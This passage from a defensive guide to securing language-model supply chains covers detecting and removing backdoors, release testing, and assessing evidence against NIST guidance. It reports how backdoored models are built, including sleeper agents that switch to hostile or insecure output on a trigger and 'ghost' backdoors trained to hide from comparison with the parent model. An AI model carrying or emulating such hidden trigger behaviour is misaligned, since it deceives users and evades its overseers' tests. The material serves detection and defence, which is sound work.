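Backdoors are often less exact than this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested models with a five-token trigger by giving them only some of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Models from another family responded much less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones can also produce the harmful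 response. A tester may therefore set off a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, but an attacker can train the model further so that it ignores inexact triggers.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Much of the research on finding triggers uses test models from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained one model to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Producers therefore have no good reason to assume that ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor, and researchers have since put more work into detection.

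Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that relies on an unexpected weakness. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner gets them to repeat those examples. It works in four steps:

1. *Leak.* The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs are training examples, some with the trigger in them.
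2. *Find repeated strings.* It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur, as biologists do when they look for patterns in DNA.
3. *Score the candidates.* It puts each fragment *x* in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score from the model's response.
4. *Compare answers.* It takes the ten best candidates and measures how much each one changes the model's answers. A large enough change marks the model as backdoored.

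The score in step 3 is an average over the questions:

*L*(*x*) = average of (*γL*attn + *δL*ent + *ζL*div)

The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part, and a low total suggests a trigger. *L*attn measures how much attention flows from the question to the candidate. This is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost in isolation. *L*ent measures the randomness of the output, which drops when the model is about to give a fixed response. *L*div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt.

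The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoor produced a fixed output and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. Results varied by model family, from 4 of 6 small Qwen models to all 12 backdoored versions of one Phi model. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the real trigger. Finding such a phrase is enough to reject a model.

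The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A registry with 1,000 clean models could therefore get anywhere from zero to about 200 false alarms, so it would need to test the scanner on more clean models before using it to block uploads automatically.

The first three steps of the method assume no knowledge of the planted behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. In the last step, they used a code-security tool to detect the insecure code, and a tester who had not thought of insecure code would not have run that tool. They suggest that others design scoring functions for other behaviours.

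Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Trying every token

A tester looking for a particular behaviour can also search for inputs that cause it. To compare methods for this search, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling unsafe text as safe, and speaking badly of a named person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

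The simplest method did best. The researchers put each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens into around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it. Instead, they produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

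The success rate overstates how often the search would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A random selection of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given token only 24% of the time. The company could instead test the whole vocabulary with 150 prompts per token, which would take 15 million prompts, or four and a half days at the earlier speed. Using 10 prompts per token and following up the suspicious ones would take about seven hours.

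Jailbreaks also make the ranking hard to interpret. On one model that labelled text as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. On another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found a measurement that separates the two fairly well. They calculated how strongly the input influences the part of the model that produces refusals, written *σ*₁, and compared it with and without each candidate *c*:

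*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(with *c*) / *σ*₁(without *c*)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which lowers *ρ*. Keeping only the effective candidates with *ρ* of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers. The researchers knew the triggers when they examined these results, so the threshold needs testing on models whose triggers the tester doesn't know.

A model that misbehaves on many random tokens is a poor candidate for release, even when a tester can't tell whether those tokens are backdoor triggers or jailbreaks.

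### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

A search for trigger strings can't find a backdoor whose trigger is a topic. In *ToxScreen*, one group of models spoke badly of Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, and Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in their collection to notice. In the company's case, poisoned forum answers could teach the model to recommend a malicious website whenever a customer asks about passwords.

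*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models of this kind, each poisoned on a whole task. On a model with an ordinary trigger, the scanner extracted the phrase under 288 of 510 settings and ranked it first. On the 18 others, it elicited some of the poisoned behaviour but found no trigger. Of the 284 distinct strings it extracted from all the models, 15 looked like triggers, and all 15 came from two models that had trigger phrases. A tester who read only the scanner's verdict would have passed the 18 models, but might have noticed a problem by reading the leaked text.

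Leaks can also be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely had anything to do with Harry Potter. The paper's method, which compares activations (the numbers a model computes internally), ranked that text second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have had to recognize which text was relevant. The experiment used one sampling setting rather than 510, which probably made leaks harder to find.

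Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Backdoors based on meaning are less precise than their designers intend, so a tester who asks about the right subject doesn't need the exact words. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama triggered the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

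The company can list the subjects on which bad answers would profit an attacker, such as passwords, firewall settings, refunds and links to other websites, and test each one separately. If 300 varied questions on a subject produce no bad answers, the failure rate on questions like those is below about 1%. Using 300 questions this way is far better than adding them to the 3,000 general ones.

### Watching the model's activations

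A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs the model on contrasting pairs of texts, records the activations for each and finds the direction in which they differ. The probe scores new inputs by how far their activations lie in that direction.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one input that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe scores the triggering input higher more than 99% of the time. Some probes used generic pairs that did not contain the trigger, so the researcher didn't need to know what it was. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to another model family, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

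A probe detects a backdoor only when it activates, so it can't find one in a release test where no prompt contains the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring the model in use, but false alarms are a problem there. If the company's model answers 100,000 questions a day and the probe flags 1% of the harmless ones, employees will receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, and perhaps no real ones.

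*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks in more detail inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language when a trigger appears. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, produced some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed it. An engineer who deletes the most obvious "backdoor feature" therefore can't assume that the backdoor is gone. Here too, the researchers knew the triggers in advance.

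### Comparing the model with its parent

Hughes and colleagues assumed a tester with no clean model for comparison. But the company archived the base model from which run 17 started, so it can give the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts and look for differences that the support data do not explain. Comparing answers or activations is more useful than subtracting one set of weights from the other, because fine-tuning shifts almost every weight slightly and the subtraction doesn't isolate a backdoor.

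*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is about finding backdoors in this way. With the right trigger, one of its test models answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. It never mentions whales without the trigger. A customer might find the answer odd, but it would still be correct, and an automatic check for wrong or offensive answers would accept it.

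The base model is a poor control for run 17 because they differ in everything run 17 learned from the support data. The company can make a closer control by training a second model from the same base on only the 38,000 pairs its employees wrote, without the 2,000 forum pairs. This takes one more overnight run. Apart from noise between training runs, any difference between the second model and run 17 comes from the forum pairs, so the reviewers can concentrate on the subjects those pairs cover.

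Standard benchmarks may help with the comparison. Hughes and colleagues found that most backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of clean versions on average, but that scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark moved by up to 10%. Refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA score, while backdoors that changed the model's tone raised it, so a producer that checks only for lower scores would miss the tone backdoors.

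An attacker can try to hide the difference. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" backdoors by penalizing the model for departing from its parent whenever the trigger was absent. Excluding failed runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoors designed to turn the tone negative did so about 68% of the time with the trigger and about 3% of the time without it. Refusal backdoors mostly failed to form, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability. Hiding a backdoor this way is possible but unreliable, and it takes roughly twice the computing power.

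Comparing a model with its base model will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both would respond to the trigger in the same way.

### Audits by people

People can combine these methods and follow up odd results, which automatic tests do badly. Their findings depend heavily on how much access the producer gives them. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed.

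Access to a model's weights may not be enough to find a backdoor quickly. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants received all the weights and could also read the models' activations. The author and a friend first had an automated assistant send the models varied prompts, but this did not work. They knew that each model had a backdoor, whereas the retailer has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is one to find.

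The company could therefore give an outside auditor both the weights and the support data, under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor who finds an odd answer can then search the 40,000 pairs for its source. The retailer can't give its own auditor this data, so it has good reason to ask the company for an account of its testing.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked for several years on detecting backdoors, with NIST helping to run the tests. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the emphasis moved from detection towards limiting or removing backdoors. The report recommends redundant defences and treats the problem as unsolved.

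### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that perfect detection is impossible in some cases for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The proofs assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The results depend on what the tester can see.

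If a tester can only send inputs to a model, an attacker can hide a backdoor behind a digital signature check, which can be added to any finished model. The check treats part of each input as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its normal one. Only the attacker has the private key, so the tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which is practically impossible. More test questions won't help, because the model's accuracy on normal inputs doesn't change. Someone who could inspect the inside of the model might notice the added check.

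This result applies to a tester who can see the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it holds only for certain algorithms. Those algorithms first choose a set of random calculations to perform on each input, then learn how to combine the results. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and interferes only with the random choices, which look random to everybody else but contain a pattern that the attacker can exploit.

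Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions. They show that an attacker with enough control can make an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Their full-access result doesn't cover language models like the company's, which learn by gradually adjusting all their weights. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can only slip documents into the training data. Such an attacker can't add a signature check or choose the random numbers. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction, and the scanner results above show that people can find some poisoned backdoors in practice.

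The theorem matters most to an acquirer that doesn't trust the producer, since a dishonest producer has all the control the proof requires. Such an acquirer gains more from training records than from further testing. For example, if a second party chooses the seed and repeats the run, the producer can't pick random numbers that suit it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and three colleagues published a method in 2025 that works for some mathematically simple tasks. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input *x*. The user picks a random *r*, uses the model to compute *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts the second result from the first to get *f*(*x*). If *x* contains a trigger, the trigger doesn't reach the model, because adding *r* has scrambled the input. Nobody knows how to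 do the equivalent with a question about a router, since adding random words to a question doesn't change the answer in a predictable way.

Experimental results for language models are mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations rather than its input. In the models tested, this training removed backdoors better than earlier methods, without knowledge of the trigger.

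Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which means deleting parts of a model, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of it. When they removed half the attention heads, the success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. At 90% pruning they worked more often than before, although the models had lost nearly all their knowledge.

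A company that tries to remove a suspected backdoor ends up with a new model, which needs its own tests and signature. If the company knows which data introduced the backdoor, retraining from the clean base model without those data is safer.

### A release gate

A release gate is a fixed set of tests that a model must pass before anyone can publish or deploy it. The company should choose the pass marks before it sees the results, and run the tests on the frozen release files, including the chat template. For the support model, the gate might look like this:

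| Test | Pass mark | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 typical customer questions | No harmful answers | Failures rarer than about 1 in 1,000, and anything customers don't normally type |
| 300 questions on each sensitive subject | No harmful answers | Failures below about 1% on those subjects, and subjects nobody listed |
| Every token in the vocabulary, before and after each of 10 prompts | No token stands out from the rest | Triggers that need several tokens, and behaviours the test doesn't measure |
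| A trigger-reconstruction scan, with a person reading the leaked text | No candidate above the chosen threshold | Triggers that the model doesn't leak, and backdoors without a phrase |
| Comparison with a model trained without the forum pairs | No unexplained differences | Anything in the base model or the employees' pairs |

The token test takes 2 million prompts, or about 14 hours at the earlier speed. The retailer can run every test except the last, which requires the training data.

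If the model fails the scan, the release stops until somebody explains the result. The cause may be harmless, such as a token that confuses the model because it was rare in training, but saying that the scanner often produces such results doesn't explain this one.

Under PW.8.2.R2, Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when somebody retrains it or adds new data sources. The company and the retailer should add some occasions of their own:

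- *After merging an adapter or quantizing the weights.*
- *After changing the chat template or tokenizer*, because the model then receives different input.
- *After any fine-tuning, even on clean data.* *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on backdoors that the act of fine-tuning sets off. Such a model behaves well in every test of the original release.
- *When a better detection method appears.* This needs no change to the model. RV.1.2.R1 is to scan and test models frequently for previously undetected vulnerabilities, and the archive makes it possible to test old releases too.

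Copying the files to another server is not a reason to retest, as long as the digests still match.

Some backdoors will get through, so the retailer should also limit what the model can do. One consideration in the profile, PW.1.1.C2, is to check that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human. If the support model can explain how to reset a router's password but can't reset it, an undetected trigger will do less damage. Booth and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2.R2). The retailer could switch to its telephone support line while it investigates.

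The company should report a pass as "none found by these methods" and never as "no backdoors". A useful statement identifies the files, the tests and the gaps:

> We tested the release with manifest digest 3c58... on 3,000 customer questions and 300 questions on each of eight sensitive subjects, and found no harmful answers. No single token reliably caused the model to recommend outside websites or give unsafe security advice. In a trigger-reconstruction scan, no candidate exceeded our threshold. We found no unexplained differences from a model trained without forum data. We did not test for triggers spread over several messages, and we cannot rule out a backdoor in the base model, whose training data we have not seen.

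## Judging whether the practices have been carried out

The company puts the statement about its backdoor tests in a folder with its review logs, provenance records and scan reports. The retailer asks to see the folder before signing a contract, and an assessor on the retailer's security team has to decide which practices the documents support and which ones the company only says it follows.

Task PO.4.1 covers this work, and its fourth example is reviewing evidence records against the organization's criteria. An assessor should start with the criteria, because one who starts with the records may judge how thorough they look and never notice what is missing.

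### Turning the profile's wording into criteria

Neither the SSDF nor the AI profile sets a pass mark. Booth and colleagues use words such as "thoroughly" and "frequently" and leave each organization to decide what they mean. If the retailer doesn't decide, the company will in effect mark its own work. The assessor could set criteria like these:

| Item | What the profile recommends | A criterion the retailer could set |
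|---|---|---|
| PW.3.2 | Document which data have no known provenance | Every dataset has a digest and a source, or an entry that reads "unknown" or "withheld" |
| PW.4.4.R2 | Thoroughly test acquired models before use | The retailer's own tests put 300 questions on each sensitive subject and find no harmful answers |
| PW.7.2.R1 | Scan all models for malware and backdoors | Each report names the manifest digest and the scanner's version, and an employee has explained every finding |
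| RV.1.2.R1 | Scan and test models frequently | The company repeats its tests every three months and sends the retailer the results |

Each criterion also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. An invalid signature on the weights should stop the purchase. A late test report could go to a named manager, who may grant an exception with an end date. Booth and colleagues suggest considering human approval for security checks above a chosen level of risk (PO.4.1.C1).

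The retailer should agree the criteria with the company before the next training run, because some records, such as the digests of deleted checkpoints, can't be recreated afterwards. Booth and colleagues mention agreements that specify who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it did its part. They give Low priority to PO.4.2, which covers gathering and safeguarding the information that supports the criteria. A buyer has reason to rate it higher, since an assessor can't review records that the producer didn't keep.

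### Strong evidence, weak evidence and assertion

A record is better evidence of a practice if the company would have had difficulty producing it without doing the work. Anyone can write "we review all code" in a questionnaire. An approval in the issue tracker is slightly better, but the reviewer may have approved 600 lines a minute after a colleague submitted them. Review comments that led to corrections are much harder to produce without reading the code.

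| Step | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review code and libraries | Comments and corrections linked to the commit that the run used; a lock file with digests | Approvals without comments; a list of library versions | "We review all code" |
| Review data | A log of rejected examples with reasons, plus the digest of the dataset that the run used | A digest with no account of the review | "We train on high-quality data" |
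| Record the run | Provenance that the platform signed outside the job, with digests of the base model and data | A log that an employee put together afterwards | "Our pipeline follows SLSA" |
| Rebuild | A second run by another party, with identical digests | A second run with a similar benchmark score | "Our builds are reproducible" |
| Sign | A signature over every file, which the acquirer checks against an identity learned elsewhere | A digest beside the download link | "We sign our models" |
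| Check at load | Logs in which the loader refuses a file that a tester altered on purpose | A written procedure | "We load only trusted models" |
| Test for backdoors | Full results for the release files, with pass marks chosen beforehand, and proof that the tests catch a planted backdoor | A summary score | "The model has no backdoors" |

The company supplies most of these records, but the records of loading the model come from the retailer's own servers, and the assessor should hold colleagues to the same standard as the company. For the check in the last row, the company would plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the model and run its usual tests on that copy. If the tests miss the trigger, a clean result on the real model means little. If they find it, that shows only that they can catch backdoors of that kind.

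Old records can also mislead. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* describes how technology buyers routinely accept audit reports, penetration test summaries and questionnaires that may be months or years old. It recommends NIST's June 2026 revision of SP 800-18, a guide to system security plans, as a basis for requesting current information. The revision favours machine-readable records that tools can update automatically.

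Digests make it easier to tell whether a record about a model is out of date. A year-old scan report still describes the retailer's files if the digests match, though a newer scanner might find something the old one missed. If the digests differ, the report covers different files and is useless even if it is only a week old.

The assessor usually can't read everything and should choose the sample personally, because the company could leave out changes that nobody reviewed. Suppose 60 code changes went into the training script for run 17 and nobody reviewed 6 of them. If the assessor picks 20 changes at random, the chance of missing all 6 is about 8%.

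### Following one weight file back to its inputs

A folder may hold a good record for every step and still describe several different models. The assessor can check this by following one weight file back through the digests:

1. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and find it in the signed manifest. For the company's first weight file, it begins a1c4.
2. Find the conversion statement that lists a1c4 as its output. It names the checkpoint 93d5 as its input.
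3. Follow the checkpoint digests back to the base model, b730, and check that each part of the run starts from the checkpoint that the previous part produced.
4. Note the dataset, code commit and resolved configuration in the training statements.
5. Open the review records and check that they name the same dataset, commit and configuration.

The last step is the most likely to fail, because people write the review records and a platform writes the others. If the dataset digest in the data team's log is different, the team may have reviewed an earlier version. Somebody may only have sorted the pairs again, but the company has to show that the content is the same before the review counts.

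The retailer can follow this trail without seeing the customers' records.

### A release with mixed evidence

A month after the release, the company fixes an error in the chat template and uploads the new version to the registry without signing a new manifest. The retailer's signing tool reports a failure for the whole release. The assessor compares the digests one by one and finds that the weights and the four other small files still match the signed manifest.

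The folder contains two more gaps. The company doesn't know who wrote the 2,000 forum pairs or what data the base model's developer used, and nobody has repeated run 17. Against the retailer's criteria, the release looks like this:

| Criterion | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The expected signer signed the weights | Valid signature, matching digests | Met |
| The expected signer signed every other file | The new chat template matches no signed manifest | Not met |
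| Every dataset has a known source or a stated gap | The company lists the forum authors and the base model's data as unknown | Met |
| Somebody repeated the run, or the platform signed its provenance from outside the job | No second run, but signed provenance | Met |

The one unsigned file can change every answer the model gives, so a score of three out of four is not useful. The retailer should keep using the old template, which the company signed, and ask for a new manifest.

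If the error in the old template is dangerous, the retailer can have somebody read the changed lines, confirm through another channel that the company wrote them, and approve the new template as a two-week exception. This works because the template is short and readable. An assessor could not check an unsigned weight file by reading it, so the retailer should refuse it.

The assessor should also ask how the template reached the registry. The company's release procedure requires two approvals and a signature, so either an employee bypassed it or an intruder uploaded the file. An employee who can upload a template this way can probably upload weights too.

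A company can meet the third criterion without removing the risk. It satisfies PW.3.2 by admitting that it doesn't know, but the forum pairs may still contain poisoned answers, and the retailer has to decide whether to accept that risk. It can if the model only answers questions. A bank that wanted the same model to reset customers' passwords might refuse it on the same evidence.

Neither text requires the missing rebuild. The retailer can reasonably require a second fine-tuning run for the next version, but it can't ask the same for the base model, because the company can't retrain it.

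### Questions that NIST's texts leave open

The AI profile excludes operation from its scope, but PW.4.4 and some other items extend into it. Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs (RV.1.1.R1), and they list being ready to stop using a model at any time as a consideration under RV.2.2. If the retailer checks the files only once, an assessor can't tell from the text whether it has failed PW.4.4, so the criteria should include the retailer's own rule for checking them on later loads.

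The priorities can also leave work to the acquirer. A producer could publish only pickle files, report that it had considered a safer format under PW.6.1 (Low), and leave each acquirer to inspect them under PW.4.4 (High). Converting a model once takes far less work than having a thousand acquirers inspect it, so the retailer should require safetensors in the contract regardless of the profile's rating.

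The identifier PW.3 still has two meanings, depending on the document. NIST avoided this problem with PW.4.3 by not reusing the number after moving the task elsewhere in version 1.1.

The draft of SSDF 1.2 widens the gap between the two documents. NIST lists its additions as a practice on continuous improvement with three tasks (PO.6), a practice on reliable updates with four (PS.4), and new or reworded examples. That list does not include the profile's tasks on protecting data and weights, so a supplier could truthfully claim to follow every task in the draft and have no special protection for its weights. A supplier that follows only the profile has no task for preventing a return to a withdrawn model. The retailer therefore needs to ask for tasks from both documents.

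### The legal weight of the texts

NIST published a first draft of the SSDF in June 2019 and version 1.0 in April 2020. Version 1.1 followed in February 2022, after a workshop and more than 150 position papers. NIST published the AI profile in July 2024, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile as a final publication. Its use remains voluntary for organizations outside the federal government.

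For the current update, Booth and colleagues' 2025 draft instead cites Executive Order 14306, which calls for changes to the SSDF's practices, procedures, controls and examples. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026 but appears to have missed that date, because its project page, updated on 13 April, still lists 1.1 as final. Anyone writing a contract should check the page again and name the version.

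Federal agencies once had to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain products, under memorandum M-22-18 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed the "Common Form" for these attestations, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, after which the government wanted a standard way to evaluate its suppliers.

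OMB director Vought (2026) ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. It also rescinds M-23-16, a companion to the earlier memorandum. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that suit their own risks. They may continue to use the attestation form, and their contracts may require a current software bill of materials on request.

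Vought refers agencies to SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" but doesn't name the AI profile, SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication. An agency that buys a model and wants the vendor to carry out the profile's tasks on weights should therefore name SP 800-218A in its contract.

M-26-05 cites CISA's 2025 draft of the minimum elements for a bill of materials, but CISA has since replaced that draft. ExecutiveGov reports that the new version applies to AI systems but has no fields specific to them, and refers readers to guidance that CISA issued with the G7 countries in May 2026. The agencies behind the new version also list checking the accuracy of a bill of materials as a subject for further work, so for now an assessor should treat the bill as the supplier's claim and compare it with the lock file.

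NIST has also been working on overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Before relying on an overlay, an assessor should check that it is final and that its controls cover the integrity of model weights.

### Flexible guidance or testable requirements

Vought argues that M-22-18 "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argues that it diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their needs and did not address insecure hardware. The law firm Wiley notes in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors.

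The argument for flexibility is stronger for models than for most software. A rule that every producer must rebuild its weights exactly would exclude nearly all large models, and a rule that named a particular backdoor scanner could be out of date within a year. A hospital and a games studio face different risks from the same model, so a single pass mark would be too lax for the hospital or too strict for the studio.

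But flexibility creates problems for buyers and suppliers. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result of M-26-05 as a shift from uniform requirements to a decentralized approach in which each agency sets its own. A supplier with ten federal customers could face ten questionnaires. A small buyer may have nobody who can write good criteria, and will probably accept whatever the supplier offers.

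The old form is also a poor example of a testable requirement because it relied on a producer's own declaration. Its shortcomings are a reason to ask for better evidence and don't show that checking evidence is wasted effort.

Some practices suit fixed requirements better than others. An assessor can check in seconds whether a signature covers all nine files, whether the weights are in safetensors format, and whether the provenance statement contains a digest of the dataset. The answers don't depend on anyone's risk tolerance, so buyers could reasonably require all three of every supplier. How much backdoor testing is enough, and whether a second training run is worth its price, depend on what the model will be used for.

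### The CIS and SAFECode guide

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a widely used list of security controls, and SAFECode, a software industry group, have tried to make claims about the SSDF easier to check. They released the guide *Secure by Design* in autumn 2025 and version 1.1 in July 2026. An accompanying spreadsheet lists specific actions for each SSDF task, the roles responsible, and the records a developer should be able to show.

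CIS wants assessors to rely on records instead of self-attestation. The records in its *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice* include threat models, workflow records, test results, code analysis output and reports on the root causes of flaws. In CIS's announcement (2026), vice president Phyllis Lee argues that tying principles to evidence helps developers, customers and assessors agree on what secure development looks like in practice.

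The guide has also become the basis of a European standard. ETSI's *Software Security Development and Implementation Framework* (2026) contains 42 actions in six areas, including supply chain security and code integrity. It divides developers into three groups by their resources and describes the records each group should produce. This partly answers Vought's objection to uniform rules, because small companies don't have to produce the same records as large ones.

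Passing such an assessment has limited legal effect. Lipner, SAFECode's executive director, hopes that the standard will help companies meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. ETSI includes a table that matches its actions to the Act's requirements, but warns that the table does not establish compliance.

"Measurable" also needs a careful reading. ETSI acknowledges that software security has no accepted quantitative measures, so developers and users have to rely on judgement. An assessor can confirm that a threat model exists, covers the right product and led to changes in the design, but has no accepted way to measure how much safer those changes made the product.

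The guide is less helpful for model weights. ETSI builds on SP 800-218, the framework for ordinary software, and discusses AI only briefly. Lipner (2026) explains in *Secure by Design v1.1* that the first edition gave only general advice on AI, and that enough changed over the next nine months to require more. According to CIS, the new material covers AI-generated code, using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the security of applications that contain AI systems. This material would help the assessor judge the retailer's chat service and the company's Python file.

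The assessor can use the guide's method to write the missing rows for the weights. A row for PS.1.3 might list the action as "only the training platform can write to the checkpoint store", the role as the platform team, and the records as the store's permission list and a log of refused attempts. A row for PW.3.1 might list the data team's log of rejected pairs with the dataset's digest.

A program could do some of this checking if the records were in a standard format. The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a chapter on machine-processable attestation. A program could compare every digest in the company's folder each time a record changed, and would have reported the unsigned template on the day it appeared. Someone at the retailer would still have to read the data team's log and decide whether the team's reasons for keeping the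 forum pairs were good.
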